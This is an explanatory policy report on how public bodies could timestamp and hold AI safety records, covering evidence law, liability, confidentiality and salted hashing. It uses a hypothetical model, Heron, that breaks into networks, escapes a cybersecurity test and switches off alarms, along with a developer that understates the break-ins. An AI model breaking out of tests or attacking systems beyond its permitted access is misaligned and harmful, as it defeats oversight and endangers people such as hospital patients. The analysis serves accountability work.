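Besides injuries and deaths, the bill would require a developer to report a model that tried to get unauthorized access to outside systems, and some near misses where only luck prevented harm. It exempts behavior that a test was designed to bring out, if the model isn't in use and the behavior doesn't indicate what it would do in use. A developer whose model broke out of a cybersecurity test might try to rely on that exemption, though this would be harder if the model had attacked a real company.

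A developer could avoid a large penalty by misstating when it discovered an incident. Suppose Larkmoor learned of an incident on May 1 and reported it on May 30. The report would be about three weeks late, and the Secretary of Commerce could impose a penalty of up to $2 million a day, or more than $40 million. If Larkmoor gave May 23 as the discovery date, the report would appear to be on time. Because Larkmoor could give an approximate period instead of an exact date, a false answer would be easier to defend.

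The Secretary could also demand the records needed to check compliance and question witnesses under oath. If Larkmoor had been sending weekly log heads, investigators could ask for the entries from early May and verify that nobody had changed them since. CAISI could countersign the heads while other Commerce officials used the department's new powers to demand the records. The bill doesn't assign CAISI that role, and developers might see CAISI differently if they knew its parent department could ask for the records.

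The hospital's lawyers would get much less from the bill. In a lawsuit against Larkmoor, they couldn't use its report or any material the company created solely to prepare it. Governments couldn't use the report in an enforcement action either, except to enforce the reporting rules themselves. These protections might persuade developers to report early and candidly, but they would also keep the most useful official date out of court.

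The lawyers could still rely on evidence they obtained independently. The March assessment of Heron would probably count, because Larkmoor wrote it to decide on a release, not to prepare a report. If a witness had countersigned the log containing the assessment, the lawyers could check the assessment's date without using the protected report.

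## What would a public body's receipt prove in court, and who would be liable if it misled people?

A public body's receipt would usually be good evidence of when a document arrived and, if it included a hash, of which version arrived. It wouldn't prove the document was true. If the document misled someone, the developer would be the obvious party to sue, because governments have broad protection against claims over falsehoods they fail to notice. Private certifiers generally lack that protection.

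### Would a court accept the receipt?

The EU gives timestamps the strongest legal support. Under Article 41 of eIDAS, its regulation on electronic identification, a court presumes that the date on a "qualified" timestamp is accurate and that nobody has changed the data since. If the Heron assessment had a qualified timestamp of March 2, the hospital's lawyers would have to prove the date wrong. The UK kept this presumption after leaving the EU, in the *Trust Services* chapter of its own version of eIDAS.

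A timestamp counts as qualified only if it comes from an approved provider and meets technical requirements, which a 2025 European Commission regulation covers in more detail. Being a public body doesn't make the AI Office or the UK institute an approved provider, but either could buy qualified timestamps from an approved company. A court can't reject an ordinary timestamp just because it is electronic or unqualified, but whoever relies on it may have to show that the clock and the signing key were reliable.

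US federal courts have no equivalent presumption for timestamps. If CAISI had issued the receipt, the hospital's lawyers would have to show that it was genuine and get past the hearsay rule, which generally excludes statements made outside court when someone offers them to prove what they assert.

Rule 902 of the Federal Rules of Evidence accepts certified copies of public records as genuine without a witness. Since December 2017 it has also covered records that an electronic system generates, as Judicature's *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* explains. Someone who understands CAISI's server could certify in writing that it produces accurate results, instead of testifying in court. Rule 902(14) lets an expert certify that a copy of a file is identical to the original, usually by comparing their hashes.

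These certificates settle only whether a record is genuine. According to the drafting committee's note, reproduced in the Colorado Judicial Branch's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, a party relying on Rule 902(13) has to deal with hearsay separately. Rule 803(8) should be enough to overcome a hearsay objection to a receipt. It admits a public office's record of its own activities unless the other side shows that the record is untrustworthy, and receiving a file is one of CAISI's activities.

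The rule doesn't cover everything inside the file. Larkmoor couldn't use the receipt to prove that Heron broke into only 3 networks, because CAISI would have no knowledge of that. The hospital's lawyers could more easily use the assessment against Larkmoor, since the hearsay rule doesn't exclude a party's own statements when its opponent offers them.

English civil courts admit hearsay and decide how much weight to give it. Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, an officer of a public authority can sign a certificate that a document belongs to the authority's records, and the court can then accept the document without further proof. If Larkmoor disputed the date, the court would probably want to see how the body set its clock, what errors the server had logged and who could edit the records.

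English courts have long presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. That presumption drew heavy criticism after the Post Office used figures from faulty accounting software to prosecute branch managers. A public body that kept its error logs would be much better able to answer a challenge to its receipt.

### What if the developer lied to the body?

A developer that lies to a US federal agency can be committing a crime even if it was not required to report anything. Under 18 U.S.C. 1001, anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction faces up to five years in prison. The law also covers using a document that the person knows is materially false.

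If Larkmoor's managers sent CAISI an assessment with 3 break-ins, knowing that there were 9, prosecutors would have a false document to show a jury. They would have much less to show if Larkmoor had sent only the hash, because a hash contains no statement about break-ins. CAISI could deal with this by asking for a short declaration with each hash. For example, a Larkmoor officer could state that the hash belongs to the Heron assessment, that staff finished it on March 2 and that no other version exists.

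Prosecutors would still have to prove that a lie in the declaration was material. In *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), the Supreme Court described a material statement as one that could influence a decision by the body receiving it. Larkmoor's lawyers could argue that CAISI signs every hash it gets, so the declaration couldn't have influenced anything. That argument would be weaker if CAISI refused to sign without a declaration.

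The federal law wouldn't normally apply to a filing that went only to Cal OES, though SB 53 has its own penalties for false statements. California also makes it a crime to file a false or forged "instrument" with a public office, but it isn't clear that a risk summary would count as one.

### How the SEC records filings without approving them

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has run a similar system for decades. Companies send it their financial reports through a database called EDGAR, which records when each one arrives and makes most of them public.

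EDGAR keeps an official filing date and a separate acceptance time. Under the eCFR's *Date of filing; adjustment of filing date*, the filing date is normally the business day the SEC receives a document that meets its requirements. Most documents that a company starts sending after 5:30 p.m. Eastern time get the next business day's date. If a technical problem outside the company's control delays a filing, the company can ask the SEC to change the date.

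The SEC's *Request a Filing Date Adjustment* (2024) warns that the agency will deny any request to change a filing's acceptance time. A company can ask for a different filing date, but it has to describe the technical problem and include the emails that EDGAR sent it about each attempt to file.

A body receiving AI safety records should also keep both the official filing date and the acceptance time. Suppose Larkmoor filed the Heron assessment at 6 p.m. on Friday, March 13, under the same rules. Its official filing date would be Monday, March 16, the day Larkmoor released the model. Someone who saw only that date couldn't tell whether the assessment arrived before the release, but the acceptance time would show that it did.

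US law also prevents companies from presenting a filing as a sign of approval. Under section 26 of the Securities Exchange Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, nothing the SEC does or fails to do about a report, even examining it, counts as a finding that the report is true. Telling a buyer or seller of a security otherwise is unlawful. *15 U.S.C. § 77w* has a similar rule for registration statements, which companies file before offering securities to the public.

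A false filing can still do damage. On May 14, 2015, a firm calling itself PTG Capital filed an offer on EDGAR to buy Avon, a cosmetics company, for $18.75 a share, when the shares had been trading at around $6.50. *SEC enables Avon stock scam, and doesn't seem to care* (Primack, 2015) reported that the offer twice called the buyer "TPG Capital" and that the law firm it named didn't seem to exist. The SEC hadn't verified who was behind the account. Avon took about an hour and a half to announce that it had received no offer.

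The false offer was still on the SEC's website the next day. A spokesman told Primack that EDGAR was "a repository for what is filed, not what is accurate", and that the SEC didn't take documents down or amend them. Leaving the document up is reasonable for an archive, since deleting it would destroy evidence, but the SEC could have put a warning beside it.

The SEC did pursue the people it held responsible. Within three weeks, it had traced the filing to an internet address in Bulgaria and persuaded a court to freeze two accounts containing about $2 million. The SEC (2015) said the filing pushed Avon's shares up by 20% and one trader made about $5,000 in excess profits. EDGAR's record of the filing was accurate throughout, but that didn't help anyone who had bought Avon shares at the higher price.

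For AI records, the body would need to verify that a filing in Larkmoor's name came from Larkmoor. It would also need a way to visibly mark a filing as disputed without removing it.

### Who could sue the public body?

Suppose an insurer sells Larkmoor a liability policy in April after seeing a receipt for the Heron assessment. In June, the attack on the hospital delays a patient's treatment, causing a lasting injury. The insurer loses money because it trusted the receipt. The patient has never heard of the receipt but argues that the public body should have caught the problem with Heron.

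The table gives the likely results for three mistakes:

- *Wrong date.* The receipt says March 2, but the assessment arrived on March 20, after the release.
- *Unchecked falsehood.* The body files an assessment that gives 3 break-ins instead of 9 and never reads it.
- *Missed falsehood.* The body reviews the same assessment and declares it adequate.

| Law | Wrong date | Unchecked falsehood | Missed falsehood |
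|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Probably not liable | Not liable | Probably not liable, unless staff skipped a required step |
| California | Probably not liable | Not liable | Probably not liable |
| England | Possibly liable | Probably not liable | Possibly liable for injury, less likely for financial loss |
| EU | Possibly liable, but few people could claim | Probably not liable | Liable only for a serious breach |

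These are predictions from older cases, since no court appears to have ruled on a receipt for an AI safety record.

**US federal law.** The Federal Tort Claims Act allows people to sue the government for its employees' negligence, but it has an exception for misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the Supreme Court held that this exception barred a claim by home buyers who had paid too much after relying on a careless federal appraisal. The exception would probably also bar the insurer's claim over the wrong date, because the insurer, like the home buyers, lost money by relying on a false statement. The insurer might cite *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), in which the Court held that the government could be liable after the Coast Guard let a lighthouse go dark, but *Neustadt* is closer to the insurer's case.

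Another exception protects decisions that involve policy judgment. It would cover CAISI's choice to file records without reading them, and most decisions about how to review them. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), an airline and passengers' families sued over a fire on a jet that regulators had certified using spot checks. The Supreme Court held that the exception protected the decision to rely on them. In *Molchatsky v. United States* (2013), a federal appeals court applied it to the SEC after investors sued over the agency's repeated failure to detect Bernard Madoff's fraud.

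The exception doesn't protect staff who skip a mandatory step. *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) concerned a baby who caught polio from a vaccine. The Supreme Court allowed a claim that an agency had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the rules required. If CAISI's rules required reviewers to compare the number of break-ins with the raw test output and nobody did, the patient could rely on *Berkovitz*. The patient would still have to show that a private reviewer would be liable under state law. A detailed checklist would probably improve CAISI's reviews but would also make this kind of claim easier.

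Under California's Government Claims Act, a public body is liable only where a statute makes it liable. It is also immune from liability for its employees' misrepresentations, whether careless or deliberate. The state's Supreme Court limited this immunity to financial and commercial losses in *Johnson v. State of California* (1968), after a foster mother sued because officials hadn't warned her that a boy placed with her was dangerous. The immunity would therefore block the insurer's claim but not necessarily the patient's.

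The patient could argue that Cal OES had broken a mandatory duty, since SB 53 requires it to review incident reports. That argument would be weak because the court held in *Haggis v. City of Los Angeles* (2000) that an obligation to carry out a task doesn't create a mandatory duty if the task itself involves discretion. Reviewing a report clearly involves discretion, since Cal OES must decide whether the report is cause for concern. A claim over the internal-use summaries would be weaker still, because Cal OES doesn't have to review them.

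A public body that records information carelessly faces more legal risk in England. In *Ministry of Housing and Local Government v Sharp* (1970), a clerk issued a certificate that left out the ministry's financial claim on a piece of land, and the ministry lost its money. The Court of Appeal held the clerk's employer, a local council, liable. In *Sebry v Companies House* (2015), the UK's company registry had recorded a winding-up order against Taylor & Sons, a healthy company, instead of Taylor & Son. Taylor & Sons collapsed after its suppliers and bank reacted. The High Court held that the registry had to take reasonable care to enter an order against the right company, but did not have to check information that others had supplied.

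The UK institute could face a similar claim if it attached a record to the wrong developer. It is less certain that the institute would owe a duty to an insurer it had never dealt with, particularly if the receipt warned against relying on it for that purpose.

English courts are reluctant to hold regulators responsible for the companies they oversee. In *Yuen Kun Yeu v Attorney General of Hong Kong* (1987), people who had lost their deposits with a company sued the official who had registered it. The Privy Council, whose decisions carry great weight in English courts, held that the official owed them no duty and that they couldn't reasonably treat registration as a guarantee.

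Liability for a review that missed a falsehood would be harder to predict. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), the House of Lords rejected a claim by cargo owners after a surveyor had passed a damaged ship that later sank. But in *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who certified a light aircraft owed a duty to a passenger injured in it. The patient would therefore have a better chance than the insurer, though it would be harder to hold the reviewer liable because the attack on the hospital was someone else's crime.

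Officials who act in bad faith can commit misfeasance in public office. Under *Three Rivers District Council v Bank of England* (2000), the claimant has to show that an official meant to harm them, or knowingly or recklessly acted unlawfully despite a likely risk of harm. An official who backdated a receipt as a favor to Larkmoor might meet that test, but one who misdated one by accident would not. Bad faith is hard to prove. The *Three Rivers* claimants, who had lost money when a bank collapsed, dropped their case in 2005 after a very long trial.

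Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU makes the EU pay for damage that its institutions cause. *Bergaderm v Commission* (2000) sets three conditions: the institution broke a rule meant to give rights to individuals, the breach was sufficiently serious, and it directly caused the damage. If the institution had little or no discretion, breaking the rule may by itself meet the second condition.

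The AI Office has little discretion when it dates a receipt, so a wrong date could meet the second condition. But a rule about receipts is probably meant to benefit the developer that sends the document. If a wrong date made Larkmoor look late and led to a fine, Larkmoor would therefore have a better claim than the insurer. The office has much more discretion when it reviews a risk assessment, so the patient would have to show that it had gravely and obviously exceeded the limits of that discretion.

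The patient would also have to show that the AI Act gives rights to people harmed by poor supervision. In *Peter Paul v Germany* (2004), the Court of Justice found that the EU's banking directives gave depositors no such rights. A court might decide differently on the AI Act because it is more concerned with health and safety than those directives were.

If the AI Office bought qualified timestamps from a company, that company could be liable for a wrong one. Under eIDAS, a court presumes that a qualified provider was negligent unless the provider proves otherwise.

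### What happened when a private certifier missed a fraud

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. EU law required an outside body to assess manufacturers of such products, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a private German certifier. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) records that TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never inspected PIP's business records or asked to examine the implants.

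PIP switched to the approved silicone before inspections and hid evidence of the unapproved kind, as the Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020) recounts. A French regulator discovered the fraud in March 2010. By then PIP had sold nearly a million of the implants worldwide, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*. PIP soon became insolvent, so many of the women with the implants sued TÜV.

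The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a €40,000 claim by Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient. According to the press release for its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine implants or read business records. But if it had evidence that a product might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also found that certifiers' role was to protect patients, and left the conditions for liability to national law. In *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, Verbruggen and van Leeuwen discuss what the judgment means for private certification in general.

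In the 2020 German case, a health insurer claimed about €50,000 for operations on 26 women. The Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, held that TÜV's contract with PIP didn't protect patients. But it found that TÜV could be liable for negligence under German law, and sent the case back to a lower court.

French courts went further. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected another 6,205 because their documents didn't establish that they had the implant model TÜV had certified. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), TÜV had to pay each successful claimant €3,000. That comes to about €40 million in total.

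In *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, confirmed that TÜV was liable. According to the ruling, TÜV's auditors had access to records showing that PIP hadn't bought enough approved gel to make its implants. In 2004 it bought none. The auditors had also played down the problems they found and become increasingly close to PIP. The court allowed claims from women outside the EU because the European safety mark had given them confidence too. It sent the remaining questions to an appeal court in Lyon.

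PIP's founder had been convicted of defrauding TÜV as well as of aggravated fraud, but TÜV was still liable for missing the signs. An AI auditor could face the same problem. If Larkmoor's assessment listed 3 break-ins and the test output in an appendix showed 9, the auditor would struggle to explain why it missed the discrepancy.

The private auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 wouldn't normally have government immunity. A court would still have to decide whether the state's audit law is meant to protect people like the patient, as the EU court did for medical devices.

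### Which burdens come with each role?

A body that only dates records has to keep its clock accurate, attach each hash to the right developer and correct its mistakes openly. It may also have to provide certificates for courts. A lawsuit over any of these duties would concern what the body itself did, and its logs should show whether it made a mistake.

A body that endorses records takes on a much larger burden. It has to decide how much to investigate, follow up on warning signs and defend its judgment if something goes wrong. Immunity may protect it from paying damages, but if it approved a false assessment, it would still have to explain why to the public.

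A public body that receives full filings without reading them can also face awkward questions. It might have no duty to check them, but anyone investigating the hospital attack would ask why nobody had opened a file that contained the true number. A witness that holds only hashes avoids this problem.

### What should the receipt say?

A receipt for the Heron assessment could use this wording:

> The Office received a file with the hash shown below at 14:02:10 UTC on March 2, 2026, from an account it has verified as Larkmoor's. The time comes from the Office's server and is accurate to within one second. The Office has not checked whether the file is true, complete or adequate, or when Larkmoor wrote it. Larkmoor is responsible for its contents. Other versions of the file may exist. This receipt is not an approval of Larkmoor or any of its models, and nobody may present it as one or rely on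 it as evidence that a model is safe. The Office publishes any correction to this receipt on its public list.

If Larkmoor sent only a hash, the first sentence should say that the Office received a hash and has never seen the file.

A disclaimer on the receipt would help the public body in an English court. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), a bank avoided liability for a careless credit reference because it had given the reference "without responsibility". But a public authority can't use a notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and it can exclude liability for other losses only if the notice is reasonable. Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, a timestamp provider can limit its liability by telling customers in advance about limits on the use of its service, provided that other people can see those limits too.

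A line on a receipt can't stop Larkmoor from advertising Heron as "government verified". The SEC's rule works because Congress made such claims unlawful. CAISI or the UK institute could put a similar ban in its agreement with each developer and publish it, but only a statute would bind a developer that hadn't agreed to the ban.

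## Could these bodies keep the records secret and secure?

Each of these bodies could legally refuse most public requests for a developer's safety records. But hackers could still steal the records, or a legal case could force their disclosure. A developer can avoid most of these risks by sending a hash instead of the record. This works only if the developer first adds a random value to the record, and it leaves the public with little to check until someone releases the text.

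### Who could get a record from each body?

| Body | Main ground for refusing the public | Who might still see the record |
|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | A complete exemption from the state's public-records law | For incident reports, state lawmakers, the Governor, state agencies and the federal government |
| EU AI Office | The AI Act's confidentiality rules and exceptions in the EU's access law | Foreign regulators, and the outside advisers of a company facing a fine |
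| CAISI | The federal exemption for confidential business information | Congress |
| UK AI Security Institute | Exemptions for confidences, commercial interests and national security | The requester, if the Information Commissioner or a tribunal orders release |

California has the simplest rule. SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports from the state's Public Records Act, so Cal OES doesn't have to weigh the public interest when a journalist asks for one. The Legislature justified the exemption by saying that publication could endanger the public or make an incident harder to deal with. According to the State Assembly, lawmakers also replaced a requirement to publish risk assessments for internal use with the confidential summaries.

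Within Cal OES, only staff with a specific need to know may see the internal-use summaries, and the Act doesn't provide for passing them on. But Cal OES or the Attorney General may send incident reports to other parts of the state government or to the federal government, after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. Even lawmakers may get a redacted copy, because companies often label information about their models a trade secret, as CalMatters (2025) notes. A federal agency that received an incident report would handle requests for its copy under federal law, which has no blanket exemption for these reports.

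*Article 78* of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and source code. Officials may request only strictly necessary data, must keep it secure, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it.

The deletion rule makes it harder to preserve evidence of what a developer reported and when. If the AI Office closed its file on Heron and deleted Larkmoor's March 16 report, it could no longer show that a later version differed from it. It could solve this by keeping the hash and the date of receipt after deleting the text.

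The public can also request documents under the EU's access law, Regulation 1049/2001. The European Commission can refuse if release would harm a company's commercial interests, an investigation or a court case, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Normally it has to examine a document before refusing. Since December 2024, however, the Commission has had a list of documents it presumes it should withhold. The list covers procedures under the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, two laws on large technology companies, and "comparable administrative procedures". It doesn't name the AI Act, but the Commission could argue that a Model Report belongs to a comparable procedure.

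That presumption is contested. No court had approved it for either technology law when the Commission adopted it, according to Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency*. Agence Europe's *NGO ClientEarth taking European Commission to EU Court of Justice* (2025) reports that ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, challenged the new rules in court in September 2025.

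The closest precedent for a request to see a Model Report involves the social network X. In September 2023, X sent the Commission its first yearly risk assessment under the Digital Services Act, and two weeks later a journalist asked the Commission for a copy. The Commission refused without assessing whether it could release any of the text. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) found that this was maladministration. The Commission had argued that it couldn't judge which passages were commercially sensitive and that disclosure would damage its dialogue with platforms. The Ombudsman replied that judging sensitivity is part of the Commission's job and that the law already requires platforms to cooperate. But the Ombudsman can't order the Commission to release anything, and the decision came more than two and a half years after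 the request.

Someone asking for the Heron report would have a weaker case than the journalist. The Ombudsman relied heavily on platforms' duty to eventually publish their risk assessments, which meant X couldn't expect all of its report to stay secret. Developers don't have to publish their Model Reports, and the Code calls for summaries only in some cases.

A general appeal to transparency probably wouldn't be enough either. In the EU General Court's *Case T‑433/24* (2026), a lawyer for TikTok's owner, ByteDance, asked for internal Commission documents about the decision to put the company under stricter rules. The court upheld the refusal because ByteDance was suing over that decision, and found the arguments about the public interest too general. It didn't decide whether the Commission could presume that releasing such documents would harm its investigations. In a case about a COVID-19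 vaccine, the same court put the manufacturer's commercial interests ahead of disclosure, an outcome that Chambers' *EU General Court technical vaccine data does not have to be disclosed* calls rare. An appeal is pending.

A rival's advisers might see more than the public does. Suppose the Commission is considering a fine against another developer and Larkmoor's assessment is in the case file. Under the European Commission's 2026 procedural rules, the other developer's outside lawyers and technical experts could normally read the assessment without redactions. They couldn't show it to their client or use it outside that case and related ones. The Commission can also disclose a business secret if it finds an overriding interest in disclosure, but must first give the owner at least a week to object.

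### How would CAISI and the UK institute handle requests?

CAISI would probably rely on Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. In the leading case, a newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, asked how much individual shops received in food-stamp payments. Lower courts had required proof that disclosure would cause "substantial competitive harm". The Supreme Court rejected that test, as the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) recounts. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has given some assurance of privacy.

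If Larkmoor kept the Heron assessment to itself and CAISI promised in writing to protect it, the assessment would probably meet that test. The Court didn't decide what happens when an agency makes no promise, so CAISI should include one in its agreement or on its receipt. Anything Larkmoor had already published would not be confidential. Someone could also argue that a note on a model's strange behavior isn't "commercial," though courts have generally read that word broadly.

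Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can face up to a year in prison and must lose their job. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that companies can't sue directly under the Act but can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their information. None of these protections keeps records from Congress, since FOIA doesn't authorize agencies to withhold information from it.

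The UK institute is part of a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. Several exemptions could cover a developer's records:

- Section 41 covers information from someone else if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that a court would act on.
- Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm commercial interests.
- Section 24 covers information that the government needs to withhold to safeguard national security.
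- Section 23 covers information that comes from, or relates to, security bodies such as GCHQ.

Sections 43 and 24 require officials to weigh the public interest in disclosure, but sections 41 and 23 don't. The public interest still matters indirectly under section 41, because it can be a defense to a claim for breach of confidence. The institute could strengthen its case for withholding records by agreeing in advance which ones it receives in confidence. It couldn't promise complete secrecy, because a requester can appeal to the Information Commissioner and then to a tribunal.

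### What does a developer risk by handing over full records?

The most serious risk is that a record could help someone cause harm. A full account of how Heron switches off a network's alarms would be useful to someone attacking a network as well as to a regulator. The EU's Model Reports could be particularly sensitive because they include samples of what the model produced in each test. Reports on internal use raise a similar problem. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the think tank IAPS, recommends that developers give regulators indicators of insider threats, but mainly in confidence rather than in public summaries.

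Commercial losses are more likely. Larkmoor's assessment might reveal an unreleased model, a test that took a year to design or a weakness that a competitor could advertise. Secrecy rules reduce this risk, but a single incident can leave copies with several public offices, and somebody could leak any of those copies.

Developers could also lose legal privilege, which lets a company keep its communications with its lawyers out of court. A lawyer's memo about Larkmoor's liability for the hospital attack would be privileged, though the Heron assessment probably wouldn't be, since staff wrote it to decide on a release. In *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a man who had voluntarily given privileged documents to prosecutors couldn't withhold them from his opponent in a lawsuit, even though he had a letter promising confidentiality. Larkmoor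 would therefore take a considerable risk by volunteering the memo to CAISI.

English courts are more accommodating and have let people show a privileged document to an authority for a limited purpose without losing the privilege against everyone else. In the EU, *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2010) held that communications with a company's in-house lawyers aren't privileged in the Commission's competition investigations. The Commission would probably take the same view under the AI Act.

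A developer's lawyers may worry most about lawsuits and fines. SB 53's exemption stops the hospital's lawyers from getting an incident report through a public-records request, but they could still demand Larkmoor's own copy once they had sued. Unlike the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act, the exemption has no rule against using the report as evidence. The AI Office can also use a developer's filings to prove that the developer broke the rules, even if the filings contain business secrets. This is partly an advantage for the public, since a safety record that nobody could use against its author would have limited value.

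### How secure are regulators' filing systems?

Regulators have lost control of confidential filings before. In 2016, hackers got into EDGAR, the SEC's filing system, and took companies' financial results before publication. The SEC charged in January 2019 that traders used the stolen information before at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October 2016 and made at least $4.1 million. The hackers had found the results in test filings, which companies send to check that a submission will work. The SEC noticed the intrusion in 2016 but didn't disclose it until September 2017, after learning that traders might have profited.

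The second case involved information with more obvious safety risks. In January 2024, an intruder broke into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used to collect reports from chemical plants. The system held assessments of the plants' weaknesses, site security plans and personal details that plants had submitted for terrorism checks. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had stolen data but couldn't rule out unauthorized access, and the breach could have affected more than 100,000 people. CISA began notifying those at risk in June. The program's legal authority had expired in July 2023, so the system still held sensitive files about six months after plants were no longer required to submit them.

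In the UK, the Legal Aid Agency discovered an attack on its online services in April 2025, and later found that the attackers had taken applicants' personal data going back more than a decade.

These cases don't show that Cal OES or the AI Office would be careless. Cal OES's reporting portal is on the page of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which should know more about defending a system than an ordinary records office. But a collection of unpublished safety records from several leading developers would attract capable attackers, including foreign intelligence services. An office can reduce the damage from a breach by separating developers' files, encrypting them and deleting those it no longer needs. CISA's files were encrypted, but CISA still had to warn people because it couldn't be sure what the intruder had reached.

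### What does sending only a hash change?

If Larkmoor sends a public body only the hash of the Heron assessment, the body can't leak the assessment itself. An intruder who copied the body's whole database would get only the 64-character hash and a date. The body would also have no assessment to release under a freedom-of-information law or pass to another agency. Sending the hash shouldn't waive privilege either, since it doesn't disclose what the lawyer wrote, though no court seems to have ruled on this.

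A hash protects the assessment against leaks from the public body, but the hospital's lawyers would still have the right to demand the file from Larkmoor, and the company would have to produce it if a court ordered it to.

Short records need extra care, because someone may be able to guess the text. Suppose Larkmoor logs this one-line result and sends the witness its hash:

> Heron broke into 9 of 40 networks.

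Someone who knows the usual wording can write out all 41 possible sentences, from 0 break-ins to 40, hash each one and look for a match. A laptop would finish in a fraction of a second. If the sentence also includes an unknown date from the past year, there are 14,965 possibilities, and allowing for 1,000 wordings raises that to about 15 million. A laptop would still check them all in seconds or minutes.

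Keeping individual hashes private and sending only log heads doesn't fully prevent guessing. If Larkmoor adds a fifth entry to a four-entry log, the consistency proof for the new head is the hash of that entry, which the witness could use to test guesses about its contents. A lawyer checking an inclusion proof could do the same with the hash of a neighboring record, such as a release decision that said only "approved" or "rejected".

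The remedy is to put a random secret value, often called a salt, in front of each record before hashing it:

hash = H(0 ‖ 32 random bytes ‖ record)

Now a guesser needs both the sentence and the 32 random bytes, which have 2^256 possible values, far too many to try. Larkmoor keeps the random value with the record and gives both to the lawyers when they are entitled to see the record. The lawyers hash the two together and compare the result with the logged hash. Larkmoor can't change the sentence to "3 of 40" and invent a new random value to match, because it would need to find another input with the same hash.

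Each record needs its own random value. If Larkmoor reused one value, showing it to the lawyers for one record would let them guess the contents of the others. The random value should also have a fixed length, so that nobody can dispute where it ends and the record begins. The nonce in a timestamp request can't serve as this value, because Larkmoor sends it to the public body openly and doesn't mix it into the hash.

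Losing the random value would be as bad as losing the file, because Larkmoor could no longer prove that the record matched the hash. A company might even lose the value on purpose. Any rule requiring developers to keep a record should therefore also cover its random value.

### What would the log still reveal?

Even with random values, a log reveals when it grows and by how much. Larkmoor's log might normally gain two or three entries a week. If it gained 40 in the second week of June, anyone reading the public heads would suspect an incident. A similar burst in February might reveal that the company was testing a model it hadn't announced.

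Sending heads on a fixed day hides the hour of each entry but not how many entries there are. Larkmoor could hide the number by adding exactly 50 entries every week and filling the unused places with dummies, but it could then claim later that an embarrassing record was a dummy. To prevent this, each dummy should be the hash of a standard phrase, such as "no record", with its own random value. Larkmoor could then prove to an auditor that an entry was a dummy, and the auditor could treat any unexplained entry as a missing record. Some weeks might have more than 50 real records, so Larkmoor would have to set a generous weekly number or hold some entries over and accept later dates for them.

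### Could officials check a record without taking a copy?

A body that holds only hashes can't review the underlying data, but it might be able to examine that data while it stays with the developer. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to research this kind of method with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for working on private data. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) gives the aim as rigorous testing of AI systems even when the model, the data or the test must stay confidential. The announcement reports no results.

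CAISI's work with OpenMined will use OpenMined's PySyft software, which lets researchers analyze private data without seeing or copying it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* (2026). Ordinarily, one side in an AI evaluation has to trust the other with something valuable. For example, a developer that receives the evaluator's questions could train its model on them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports an evaluation designed to avoid this risk. The European Commission has a cruder protection for its own tests. It can order a developer to turn off any logging that would record what the Commission does with a model.

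The agreement concerns evaluations of AI systems, but similar software could help with safety records. CAISI might send Larkmoor a small program that counts the break-ins in the raw results of all 40 runs. Larkmoor would check that the program couldn't copy anything else, run it and return only the count. If the count was 9 and the assessment listed 3, CAISI would know something was wrong without holding the raw results.

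Larkmoor could cheat by running the program on altered results. A countersigned hash of the raw results would help. If Larkmoor had logged one in March, the program could hash the file before counting and report both the hash and the count. CAISI would also need assurance that Larkmoor had run the program unchanged. Even then, the check would show only that the results hadn't changed since Larkmoor logged the hash, and staff could have altered them before that.

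### What could the public check?

Secrecy protects developers from embarrassment as well as from real harm, and outsiders can't easily tell which is at stake. In the *Argus Leader* case, Justice Stephen Breyer wanted to keep a rule that the government could withhold a company's information only if releasing it would genuinely harm the company's economic or business interests. According to the Department of Justice, he argued that the public shouldn't lose a tool for examining how officials deal with companies just because both sides prefer secrecy. The European Ombudsman found that people need timely information about an online platform's risks to decide whether it is safe to use.

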